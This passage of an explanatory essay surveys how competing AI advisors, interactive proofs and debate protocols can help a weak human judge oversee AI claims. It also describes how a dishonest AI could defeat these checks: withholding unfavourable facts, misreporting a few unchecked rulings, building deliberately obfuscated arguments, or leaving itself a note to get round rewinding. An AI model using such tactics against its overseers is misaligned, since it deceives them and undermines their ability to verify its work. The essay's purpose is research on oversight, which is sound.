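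Several misaligned AIs may do much better. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider AI systems that commit to rules for conversing with a user, who then talks to all of them and decides. Their main condition is that some weighted mix of the AIs' payoffs comes close to the user's own. If U₁ to U_k are the AIs' payoffs and u is the user's, all on a scale from 0 to 1, there must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

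|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. The smaller ε is, the better the match.

Suppose a doctor consults two AIs, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug. Both AIs value the patient's health as the doctor does, but each also gets a bonus of 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If the doctor must choose one of the two drugs, the average of the AIs' payoffs is the patient's health plus 0.2 whichever drug the doctor picks, so the biases cancel and ε is 0.

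The condition fails if the doctor can also prescribe nothing. Every weighted mix now favors at least one of the drugs over no treatment by 0.2 or more, and ε can't be lower than 0.1. Suppose both drugs give every patient a benefit of 0.5. Half the patients have mild cases and would get 0.6 without a drug, while the other half have serious cases and would get 0.3. A doctor who can't tell the cases apart prescribes a drug, and we can assume a coin toss decides which. In a mild case, each AI then expects 0.5 plus half its bonus, or 0.7. It would get only 0.6 if the doctor knew the case was mild and prescribed nothing, so neither AI mentions it. A third AI with an equal bonus for prescribing nothing would restore the condition.

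When the condition holds, and an aligned AI could lead the user to her best decision, Collina and colleagues prove that she ends up at most 2ε worse off in any equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned AI. The proof resembles Milgrom and Roberts's argument about a judge who maximizes the parties' total benefit:

1. Any of the AIs could switch to behaving as a perfectly aligned AI would. The user would then learn her best action and take it, whichever AI had switched.
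2. In an equilibrium, no AI gains by switching. Each therefore does at least as well in the equilibrium as it would if the user took her best action.
3. The same is true of any weighted mix of their payoffs.
4. For the right mix, that payoff plus a constant is within ε of the user's in both situations, so the equilibrium can be at most 2ε worse for her.

The second step requires the AIs to respond to one another. In a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge's payoff is the sum of the two attorneys' payoffs. If each attorney ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defender designs a test that clears all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones. After hearing from both, the judge is right two thirds of the time, the same as if she had convicted everyone. Consulting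 several AIs with different biases may therefore achieve little if their developers don't take the competition into account.

Collina and colleagues also consider a user who evaluates all the AIs and signs a contract with only the best one. The 2ε guarantee still holds, and it no longer depends on whether an aligned AI could lead her to her best decision. If every available AI were much worse than an aligned one, any of them could win the contract by behaving like an aligned one, and at least one would gain by doing so.

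It is harder to establish whether real AI systems meet the condition. Collina and colleagues created 100 AI film raters by rewording the instructions to a language model, then looked for a weighted mix that matched average human ratings. The best mix had about 75% less squared error than the best single rater, though a simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single rater. These results are encouraging, but the experiment measured average error, while the theorem requires a close match for every action and state.

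The condition also holds with high probability if there are enough AIs whose payoffs equal the user's on average and whose errors are independent. By Collina and colleagues' formula, 415 such AIs are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability when there are ten possible actions and ten states. But developers often use similar data and training methods, so their systems' errors may not be independent. If all the systems share a bias, adding more won't average it out, just as adding a third drug company's AI wouldn't help the doctor discover that a patient needs no drug.

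## One advisor against two in the laboratory

In some experiments with a second advisor, the advisors are rivals, each trying to sell their own good, while in others they are opponents who want different answers to the same question. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for full revelation applies only to opponents. An opponent that has read the manufacturer's file can show the purchasing officer the failed safety test. A rival that has read only the file on its own ventilator can't do this, and can only try to win her business by being more open about its own product.

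The rival manufacturer's AI in the earlier examples was an opponent in this sense. If a hospital asks two manufacturers to have their AIs present their own machines, it gets rivals.

### Rivals disclose more

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, added competing advisors to the game with numbers from 1 to 5. The 173 participants, at the University of Nottingham, kept their roles for 30 rounds and got no feedback. In the baseline, one advisor had a number and could either report it truthfully or leave a blank. In the competitive version, two advisors each had their own number. The judge saw both messages side by side, guessed both numbers and named the advisor she preferred. A computer then picked her preferred advisor with 75% probability and the other with 25%. Only the advisor it picked earned anything from the round, and the judge's earnings depended on how accurately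 she had guessed that advisor's number.

| | One advisor | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s disclosed | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Share of 2s disclosed | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Share of 3s disclosed | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Share of 4s disclosed | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Share of 5s disclosed | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competing advisors had a good reason to disclose more. When one disclosed and the other left a blank, judges preferred the one who disclosed in 97% of cases. Advisors expected judges to interpret silence about as harshly with two advisors as with one. They thought judges would guess 2.21 after silence with one advisor and 2.18 with two. Sheth's advisors were responding to a real preference among judges, whereas Farina and Leccese's overestimated how suspicious judges were.

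The judges were no more skeptical. Their guesses after silence hardly changed even though the hidden numbers were lower, so their average error after silence grew from 0.44 to 0.62. They also didn't guess lower when a blank appeared next to a disclosed number than when both advisors left blanks. They still earned more than judges in the baseline, because they saw fewer blanks and could avoid the advisors who left them. Sheth calculated that this gain would have been smaller, and only marginally significant, if the computer had picked each advisor equally often.

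Rivalry can therefore help a judge who doesn't understand silence, as long as she prefers advisors who disclose. But rivals still hid more than half of their 2s. An opponent with the same information would have had a reason to prove every 2.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Sheth contrasts these results with Ginger Jin's study of American health maintenance organizations, a type of health insurer. In more competitive areas, these insurers became less likely over time to disclose their quality through a national accreditation body. Sheth suggests that insurers could build local reputations and compete on price, which the advisors in the experiment could not do.

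### Buyers who drop their guard

Sheth's judges knew the answer as soon as they saw a number. Buyers often have a harder task, because a seller shows them a favorable selection of evidence and they must work out how much to discount it. In *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, Zhang (2018) describes a joint experiment with Stefan Penczynski that tested 160 students at the University of Mannheim on this task.

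Each seller had a product worth between 200 and 1,000 points. The seller knew its value and had ten measurements of it, with a typical error of 100 points. The seller could show the buyer any of these measurements before the buyer made a bid. The rules rewarded a buyer for bidding exactly what she thought the product was worth, while the seller earned more from a higher bid. In one version, each buyer faced a single seller. In the other, she saw what four sellers had disclosed, chose one of them and bid for that seller's product.

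| | One seller | Four rival sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Their average minus the true value | 75 | 46 |
| Buyers' discount from that average | 67 | 14 |
| Average bid minus the true value | 6 | 25 |
| Buyers' average earnings | 40 | 43 |

Competition again made sellers more open, and buyers tended to choose those who disclosed more. But buyers became much less cautious. With one seller, they bid 67 points less than the average of the measurements they saw, which was nearly enough to correct for the selection. With four sellers, they needed to deduct only about 39 points for the sellers they chose, but they deducted 14. Their earnings were therefore almost the same as with one seller.

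In another version, sellers could secretly buy five more measurements. Buyers knew this was possible but couldn't tell whether a seller had done it. They increased their discounts to 73 points with one seller and 19 with four. With one seller, the average bid was then within two points of the true value. So these buyers could allow for selection, at least on average, but they allowed for it much less when sellers were competing.

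Zhang tested three possible explanations with 93 new buyers, who bid for products after seeing what sellers had disclosed in earlier sessions. Buyers might have wanted to reward a seller for being open, so in the first game their bids had no effect on any seller's earnings. Choosing a seller might have given them a feeling of control, so in the second game Zhang also imposed the choices that earlier buyers had made. Buyers might have thought that competition had made the sellers' selections less biased, so the third game used disclosures from four sellers who had not competed with one another. The average discount was below two points in all three games. In the third, the average bid was 56 points above the true value.

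Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, traced the effect to how the experimenters described the situation, finding that the label "competitive" instead of "monopolistic" alone made buyers less cautious. This also happened when they repeated the experiment, and the loss of caution offset the benefit of the extra disclosure. They compare it to the Peltzman effect, in which people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, as a driver might drive faster when wearing a seat belt. Firms could exploit this by making their market seem more competitive than it is.

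Competition between advisors helped Sheth's judges but did little for Zhang's buyers, probably because a disclosed number needed no interpretation. The hospital's purchasing officer is more like Zhang's buyers. If four suppliers' AIs each show her favorable passages about their own ventilators, she still has to allow for what each one left out, and she may be less inclined to do so than if she had heard from only one.

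Rivalry can also make advisors less honest if the judge can't check what they say. In the *Trust me* (2022) experiment, sellers with low-quality products lied more when they competed, even if lying was costly to them and they were highly averse to guilt. Buyers hardly changed their beliefs or purchases in response to the extra lies, and both sides earned less. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, point out that these sellers compete for customers but don't provide competing information about the same thing.

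### Opponents who choose tests

In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) studied real opponents in a version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, with red balls in place of guilty defendants. A computer drew one ball at random from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones. The judge earned money for guessing its color correctly, and the first advisor earned money if the judge guessed red. This advisor didn't know the color but could choose an accurate test, a biased test or no test. The biased test reported all red balls and 20% of blue balls as red. The judge saw which test the advisor chose and its result.

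Out of 100 balls drawn this way, the biased test would report red for all 30 red balls and 14 of the 70 blue ones, or 44 in total. A report of red would be right 68% of the time, so the judge should believe it. A lone advisor therefore does better with the biased test than with the accurate one, because the judge guesses red 44 times instead of 30.

In the other version, an opponent earned money if the judge guessed blue. The opponent saw the first advisor's test and its result, and could then run another test. One option was the mirror image of the biased test: it reported every blue ball as blue, but also 20% of red balls. We can work out what happens if both advisors use their biased tests:

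1. The first test reports 44 balls as red, and the opponent tests these again.
2. The second test reports 20 of them as blue. Of these, 14 really are blue and 6 are red.
3. The judge should guess blue for all 20, because that is right 70% of the time.
4. The first advisor is left with 24 guesses of red, fewer than the 30 that the accurate test would have brought.

In theory, then, the first advisor should always choose the accurate test when there is an opponent.

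Wu and Ye recruited 197 students at the University of Arizona, 92 for the version with one advisor and 105 for the version with two. The students played 30 rounds and learned the outcome after each. Adding an opponent raised the judges' rate of correct guesses from 86% to 93%. But the first advisors changed their behavior much less than the theory predicts.

| First advisor's choice | Alone | With an opponent | Theory with an opponent |
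|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test | 25% | 34% | 100% |
| Biased test | 66% | 48% | 0% |
| No test | 9% | 17% | 0% |

The fall in use of the biased test was statistically significant, but the rise in use of the accurate test was not. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the improvement in the judges' information to the opponents' own tests and 27% to the change in first advisors' behavior. They suspect that some of the first advisors who often ran no test were confused by the more complicated game. When they left these people out, the two contributions were equal.

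The judge can gain a lot from an opponent even if the first advisor stays biased. With only the first advisor's biased test, the judge can be right about 86 balls in 100. If the opponent responds with the mirror-image test, the judge can be right about 94, because two tests with opposite biases reveal many of each other's errors.

First advisors had little reason to switch from the biased test, because opponents and judges didn't reliably punish them for using it. When that test reported red, opponents responded with their own biased test 56% of the time and with no test 14% of the time. When two biased tests disagreed, judges correctly favored blue in 77% of cases. As a result, first advisors earned about the same from the biased test as from the accurate one. Wu and Ye reproduced much of this pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes are more expensive.

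The effect in this experiment was in the direction that the theory of competing tests predicts, but not of the predicted size. The experiment also gave the opponent advantages that the officer couldn't count on. The opponent's tests were free, the opponent could respond to the first result, and neither advisor could hide a test or its result.

### Opponents who can lie at a price

Albertazzi and colleagues tested a case in which advisors know the facts but can misreport them. A computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, most often within 25 of zero, and the judge had to say whether it was positive or negative. One advisor always wanted her to say "positive" and the other "negative". Both knew the number, and each privately reported a number to her. An advisor lost 25/3 points for each unit of difference between the report and the true number, or 100 points for an exaggeration of 12.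 In the comparison version, only one advisor reported while the other watched.

On average, judges made no better decisions with two advisors than with one, even though they could compare the two reports and an advisor might hesitate to lie if the other was likely to contradict the lie. Each advisor who reported spent about as much on lying as a lone advisor did, so total spending roughly doubled. Because each advisor also misled the judge less often, the advisors were worse off, and the combined earnings of all three people fell.

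Judges sometimes trusted false reports and sometimes rejected true ones. Both versions had an equilibrium in which the judge always decides correctly. People did not reach it, but they did better than in the least informative equilibria. These results fit Vaccari's theory, in which a judge with two options can choose wrongly even though both opposed advisors know the answer.

These results don't contradict Milgrom and Roberts, whose argument applies only when the truthful advisor can prove its claim. The judge in this experiment had two conflicting numbers and could check neither, much like the officer with the disputed leak rate.

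Albertazzi and colleagues also reviewed experiments in which advisors could lie without penalty, and found mixed results. When advisors reported on a single quantity, Battaglini and colleagues, and separately Minozzi and Woon, found that a second expert did not improve decisions. According to Wu and Ye, Battaglini and colleagues concluded that the extra information tended to confuse the decision maker. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, found that a second advisor helped when a decision had several dimensions. They tested a theory in which each advisor shares the decision maker's interests on one dimension and so can be trusted about that part of the decision. Such advisors help by covering different parts of the decision, which is not how an opponent helps in the disclosure game.

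The penalty for lying may also matter. In 2008 Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins found that competition between two experts led them to tell the truth and improved decisions. Albertazzi and colleagues note that these experts lost a fixed sum for every false statement, so a small lie cost as much as a large one. In Albertazzi and colleagues' own experiment, a slight exaggeration cost very little. This could explain some of the difference between the results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Boudreau and McCubbins did not control judges' initial beliefs.

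### Who questions the parties

Lawyers have long argued about whether the parties or the judge should control the search for evidence. In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek compared the two arrangements. In the adversarial version, two opposing parties decided what to bring out and how to present it, while a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the investigation and the parties served only as witnesses. One of the parties deserved to lose and knew a discrediting fact.

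Auditors enforced a rule against perjury. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, it covered embellishment as well as outright falsehood, and anyone who broke it could forfeit all their potential earnings. The parties had a strong reason not to lie but could still try to hide the fact, much like an advisor in the disclosure game.

When the discrediting fact was entirely private, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party had a clue about the fact, the adversarial procedure did better on both counts. With a clue, that party presumably knew where to look, whereas an opponent without one had no better idea than the referee of what to ask.

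For the hospital, this is a reason to give the opponent access to the manufacturer's file. If the opponent has no idea that a safety test is missing, the officer might learn more by questioning the manufacturer's AI herself. But the experiment compared control by the parties with control by the referee, and both parties were present under each procedure, so it can't show how much the second party contributed.

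In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) examined the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's theory predicts that the adversarial procedure will be more accurate in these cases, because the judge can hold the lack of proof against the party that was more likely to have had it. The referees did not reason this way. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial procedure to divide the money at stake equally, and they were less accurate.

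Without that inference, the adversarial procedure loses its advantage in Shin's model. In the earlier example, the officer made 10 errors by turning down all 40 undecided ventilators. If she had tossed a coin for each one, she would have made 20 errors on average, the same number as with a neutral investigator. So if the second advisor may have no evidence, the judge can still be left having to infer something from silence, which people had trouble doing in the games with one advisor.

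Two presenters may also reduce a judge's bias, whatever they disclose. In 1972 John Thibaut and colleagues had either one person or two people present the facts of a case to someone who had already formed an opinion about it. The earlier opinion had less influence on the final decision when there were two presenters. Because this effect came from how people presented the facts, a hospital could use it even with a single AI by asking the AI to set out the two cases separately. It is unclear whether the benefit would survive if the AI favored one side.

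### A more direct test

None of these experiments tests the simplest form of Milgrom and Roberts's argument. Such a test would compare two versions of the numbers game, identical except that one adds an opponent who knows the same number, can prove it for free and wants a low guess. Neither advisor could lie, and the judge would get no help interpreting silence.

Data from Jin and colleagues allow a rough prediction of how often a judge would hear nothing from two opposed advisors. In their version with fixed roles, single advisors disclosed 97% of their 5s but only 11% of their 1s, and disclosed nothing in about 35% of cases overall. If an opponent behaved as a mirror image, disclosing 97% of 1s and 11% of 5s, and decided independently of the first advisor, both would be silent in only about 3% of cases. This assumes that advisors would behave the same way with an opponent present, which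 Wu and Ye's results give some reason to doubt.

A more informative experiment would also vary what the opponent knows. If judges become less cautious when there is an opponent, as Penczynski and colleagues' buyers did with competing sellers, an opponent who knows nothing could do harm. With a single advisor, Jin and colleagues' judges guessed 2.24 after silence, about 0.5 above the average hidden number. If an uninformed opponent joined, the first advisor hid the same numbers, and the judge felt safe enough to guess 3 after silence, her guess would be about 1.3 too high on average, which is worse than without the opponent.

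## Claims too long for the judge to check: one prover or two

A judge can miss a fact that nobody has hidden, because she has no time to look for it. Suppose an AI drafts a supply contract with 10,000 clauses for the hospital's purchasing officer and claims that every clause complies with the hospital's rules. She can open any clause, and a lawyer can tell her whether it complies, but she has time for only 300 of these rulings. If she picks clauses at random, her chance of missing every bad one depends on how many there are.

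| Bad clauses out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 | Less than one in a million |

The length of the contract hardly matters. If a share ε of the clauses is bad, the chance that q random checks miss them all is about

(1 − ε)^q,

so 3/ε checks bring the risk down to about 5%. When 1% of clauses are bad, 300 checks are enough for a contract of 10,000 clauses or 10 million. A single bad clause is another matter. The officer finds it only 3% of the time, and she would need 9,500 rulings to find it 95% of the time.

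An opponent that knows which clause is bad can name it, and the lawyer can settle the matter by ruling on that one clause. If the named clause turns out to be fine, the officer has wasted only one check. In the disclosure game, an opponent helped by showing the judge facts that the first advisor had withheld, but here it only has to tell her which clause to check.

Fewer checks also mean fewer mistakes in checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a reviewer who sometimes errs and rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If the lawyer wrongly faults a sound clause 1% of the time, a flawless contract passes all 300 checks only 5% of the time. If the error rate is 0.1%, it passes 74% of the time. An opponent reduces the number of checks to one, although it will presumably choose the clause most likely to confuse the lawyer.

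### How one prover can convince a weak judge

For some claims, a judge can find a single error among millions of steps without any opponent. Computer scientists call the method an *interactive proof*. The judge questions a powerful prover she doesn't trust, choosing some of her questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince her of any true claim, and no prover, however clever, can have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

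Checking a matrix product shows how this is possible, though here the prover only supplies the answer. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product C. Redoing this by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. The judge can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If even one of the million entries in C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Repeating the test 20 times, with a new random list each time, reduces the chance of missing the error to at most one in a million.

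This works much better than looking up entries at random because each comparison mixes many entries together. Interactive proofs do something similar with polynomials. Suppose the AI has 10,000 yes-or-no answers, written as ones and zeros. Some polynomial of degree at most 9,999 takes these values at the points 1 to 10,000. Changing one answer produces a different polynomial, and the two agree at no more than 9,999 points. If the judge compares them at a point chosen at random from a billion, she will almost certainly notice the change.

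In a paper published in 1992, Adi Shamir used polynomials in this way to prove that a judge with limited computing time can verify, with a single prover's help, the answer to any question in *PSPACE*. This class contains every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The memory may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Working this out may mean examining more positions than any computer could get through, but it doesn't require storing them all at once.

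### When the steps depend on human judgment

The theorem requires a computation whose every step the judge could write out as a formula. The officer's contract doesn't qualify, because each step depends on the lawyer's opinion. Theorists model such a source of answers as an *oracle*, which anyone can query but whose inner workings nobody can describe. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) mentions human judgment and the web as examples.

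Polynomials help little with such an oracle. The lawyer can rule on clauses 1 to 10,000, but the random point might be 7,304,118, which matches no clause. The polynomial's value there depends on all 10,000 rulings, so the judge can't check it without obtaining them all.

A result *relativizes* if it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which holds that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

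No cleverer set of questions can solve the problem in general. Suppose some procedure lets the officer accept a flawless contract after at most 300 rulings, and one clause, chosen at random, is then changed so that it breaks the rules. A dishonest AI can send the same messages that an honest one would have sent about the flawless contract. Unless one of the officer's rulings concerns the changed clause, she sees no difference and accepts. The AI therefore fools her at least 97% of the time.

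*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for oracles that give random answers. No single-prover method can verify every computation of t steps with far fewer than t questions to the oracle. Allowing many rounds of conversation doesn't help, and neither does assuming that a dishonest prover has limited computing power, which is how cryptography usually gets round such obstacles.

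### What a second prover restores

With an opponent, the judge can again decide any problem in PSPACE, as in Shamir's theorem, and this time the result relativizes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved this in *AI safety via debate*, which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly.

Their method can settle claims that no single clause refutes, such as the AI's claim that exactly 37 of the 10,000 clauses break the rules when the true number is 38.

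1. The AI must say how many bad clauses are in each half of the contract. The two figures have to add up to 37, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. The opponent points to a half with a wrong figure.
3. The AI divides that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and the opponent again picks one that is wrong.
4. After at most 14 divisions, the two sides disagree about one clause, and the lawyer rules on it.

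The officer does a few additions and needs one ruling. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ, halving the range n times. For n = 100, a hundred short exchanges settle a claim about more than 10³⁰ numbers.

The general proof treats every question in PSPACE as a game. The claim is true if the first player has a move such that, whatever the second player replies, the first has another move, and so on until a final position that the judge can check. One AI plays the first side and its opponent plays the other. The first AI can always win if the claim is true, and the opponent can always win if it is false. The argument works with any oracle because nobody consults the oracle until the final position.

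More rounds let the judge answer harder questions. Without help, she can answer only what she can work out herself. If a single advisor gives her a written proof, with no conversation, she can also answer questions whose answers have short, easily checked proofs. Each further reply adds another level of difficulty, and reaching PSPACE requires a number of rounds that grows with the length of the question.

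The judge must still be able to check something at the end. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debate therefore relies on verifiable messages, as the disclosure game does, but the judge needs to verify only the last one.

Debate also assumes that both sides play as well as possible. Irving and colleagues describe their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," as an empirical matter. Chen and colleagues object that the theory needs two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful, and that these conditions may not hold. An opponent doesn't help the judge if it can't recognize a bad clause or if it gains by keeping quiet.

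How much this matters depends on what the judge could do alone. Suppose the opponent exposes a bad contract with probability p. Relying entirely on the opponent is better than making 300 random checks if p is above 3% when one clause is bad, but p must be above 95% when 100 clauses are bad. She can also hear the opponent's objection and still make 299 random checks. The danger is that she stops making the random checks because there is an opponent.

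### One prover, if the claim can survive some errors

Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough for some claims that matter, although it cannot be enough in general. Their main case is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong.

Suppose the hospital will sign the contract if at least 9,500 of its 10,000 clauses comply. If only 9,000 comply, the AI must misreport at least 500 of the 10,000 rulings (5%) to make the contract seem acceptable. Sixty random checks would then expose at least one false report about 95% of the time. But if 9,499 clauses comply, the AI needs only one false report, and the officer again has only a 3% chance of finding it with 300 checks.

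She must also stop the AI from changing its reports after it learns which ones she will check. Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol for robust computations does this as follows.

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the judge a short code, computed from the whole list, which works like a fingerprint. Finding another list with the same fingerprint would take an impractical amount of computing.
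2. The AI proves that it has a list matching the fingerprint, and that the claimed result follows if the answers on the list are correct. The oracle plays no part in this step, because its answers are now just data, so standard cryptographic proofs work.
3. The judge picks about 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

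If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, she has at most an e⁻², or 13.5%, chance of missing all the false ones, and repeating the check reduces that chance further. If the fraction is ε or less, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. When ε is 1%, she needs 200 rulings, however long the contract is.

An honest AI needs all 10,000 rulings itself, and when the oracle is a person, the AI would probably have to predict them. The judge rejects after a single mismatch, so an AI that got 1% of its predictions wrong would fail a review of 200 checks about 87% of the time. She could allow a few mismatches, but she would then need more checks to catch a dishonest AI.

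Robustness is harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers, because one wrong answer can misdirect the rest of an inquiry. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional human mistakes but doesn't make a fragile claim robust against a dishonest prover. If five lawyers ruled on each of 10,000 clauses, the AI could hide the one bad clause by misreporting three of the 50,000 rulings, a smaller share than the one in 10,000 it would need to misreport with one lawyer per clause.

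Their other case is an oracle whose answers follow a polynomial of fairly low degree, which the judge can query at any point, including points that don't correspond to real questions. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge checks the answers against the oracle at one random point, so she needs only one query, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. This can work for any database if someone the judge trusts encodes it and answers her query, but not for a lawyer's opinions, which lack this algebraic structure.

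*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way to do without an opponent. If the oracle signs each answer with an unforgeable digital signature, the AI can prove that it holds genuine answers to all the questions and that the claimed result follows from them. This suits a laboratory that signs its test results. It is less useful for the contract, because the lawyer would have to judge and sign all 10,000 clauses, which is the work the officer was trying to avoid.

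### Rewinding the prover

Unlike a human prover, an AI prover may run on a computer the judge controls. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this to replace the cryptography. The judge saves the AI's state just after it has worked out its answers. She asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The AI can't adapt its second answer to her first question, because the restored version never received that question.

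The method still requires robustness, but only for the case at hand, whereas Chen and colleagues define it for every possible input. The method takes roughly 1/ε oracle queries and no longer relies on assumptions about what the AI can't compute. Guan and colleagues consider avoiding such assumptions an advantage because AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny. They point to recent AI-discovered results that are still under review. If correct, these results would give a faster algorithm for a problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends.

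They tested the method on computations with between 256 and about 67 million oracle questions. The oracle was an image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, modeled on the judge in an early debate experiment by Irving and colleagues. The verifier asked the oracle a median of about 76 questions, and the risk of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. Checking became faster than repeating the computation at around seven million questions, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The formula for random checks implies that 76 questions can give a risk that low only if a false result requires wrong answers to about 30% of the computation's questions, a condition few contracts would meet.

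The protection disappears if the AI can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file or send messages over the internet could leave itself a note about the first question.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

An opponent can find the one bad clause by reading all 10,000. It can't check an argument this way if the argument has more steps than it can examine, and a dishonest debater can deliberately make an argument that long.

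Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debates between people on physics questions. They had found ways to counter several simpler tricks. For example, to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their statements, they planned to save a copy of an AI debater at each statement so that its opponent could question the copy later, much as a judge does by rewinding. But they had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong and that some step must therefore be false, but neither knows which.

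Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater shows that it has prime factors with a test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about where the factors are, which can be far harder than showing that they exist. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to tell apart.

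A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. It chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. Then it argues that this claim implies the answer, and defends the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the debater uses ten unrelated claims of this kind, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, but the opponent has no quick way to find a false one.

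The honest opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them must be, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks is correct. Honest arguments in these debates were long too, and some had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to favor the honest side.

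Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument that is either short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. The second condition is essentially the one under which Chen and colleagues can do without an opponent.

### Debates about stable claims

Researchers have since changed the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. An early remedy required the debater to write out its whole argument in steps a person could judge. That prevents obfuscation but gives up debate's main attraction, that the two sides can go straight to the point in dispute.

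*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps that advantage and gives the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

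Suppose a false claim rests on an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. The prover must then show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do reliably without knowing where the flaw is. The estimates are consistent with the argument always containing a false step, so they don't support the conclusion, and the prover loses.

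This defense can also lead the judge to reject true claims. If all 1,000 steps are correct, an estimate of 99.9% for each is slightly too low, but the difference is too small for a judge to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. An honest prover with a stable argument can always win. If no stable argument exists, the judge may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover on average, without much more computing power than the prover.

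A 2025 preprint of this work defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three new co-authors found and corrected the error. The guarantee against false claims still holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover plays. AISI lists further problems for research. The new rules no longer let the two sides rebut each other's statements, and an honest prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which estimate to challenge.

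Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed the first two limitations for the same class of stable claims. In their example, an AI called Alice wants to justify a statistical assumption, and the judge will accept it if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says which papers do. Her opponent, Bob, can respond in one of two ways:

- If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, Bob picks one of those at random for closer examination. For her conclusion to be false, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is a quarter of the ones she listed, so he has at least a 25% chance of picking a lie.
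- If she says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, one false report could reverse the result. Bob points this out, and Alice loses.

Alice may have to defend her report on the chosen paper by repeatedly breaking it into smaller claims. If Bob has at least a one in ρ chance of picking a falsehood at each step, then after d steps he has at least a one in ρᵈ chance of reaching one that the judge can see is false. With ρ = 4 and three steps, that chance is at least one in 64, so about 190 attempts are enough to expose a false claim 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, examining every branch over three steps would mean checking 970,299 claims.

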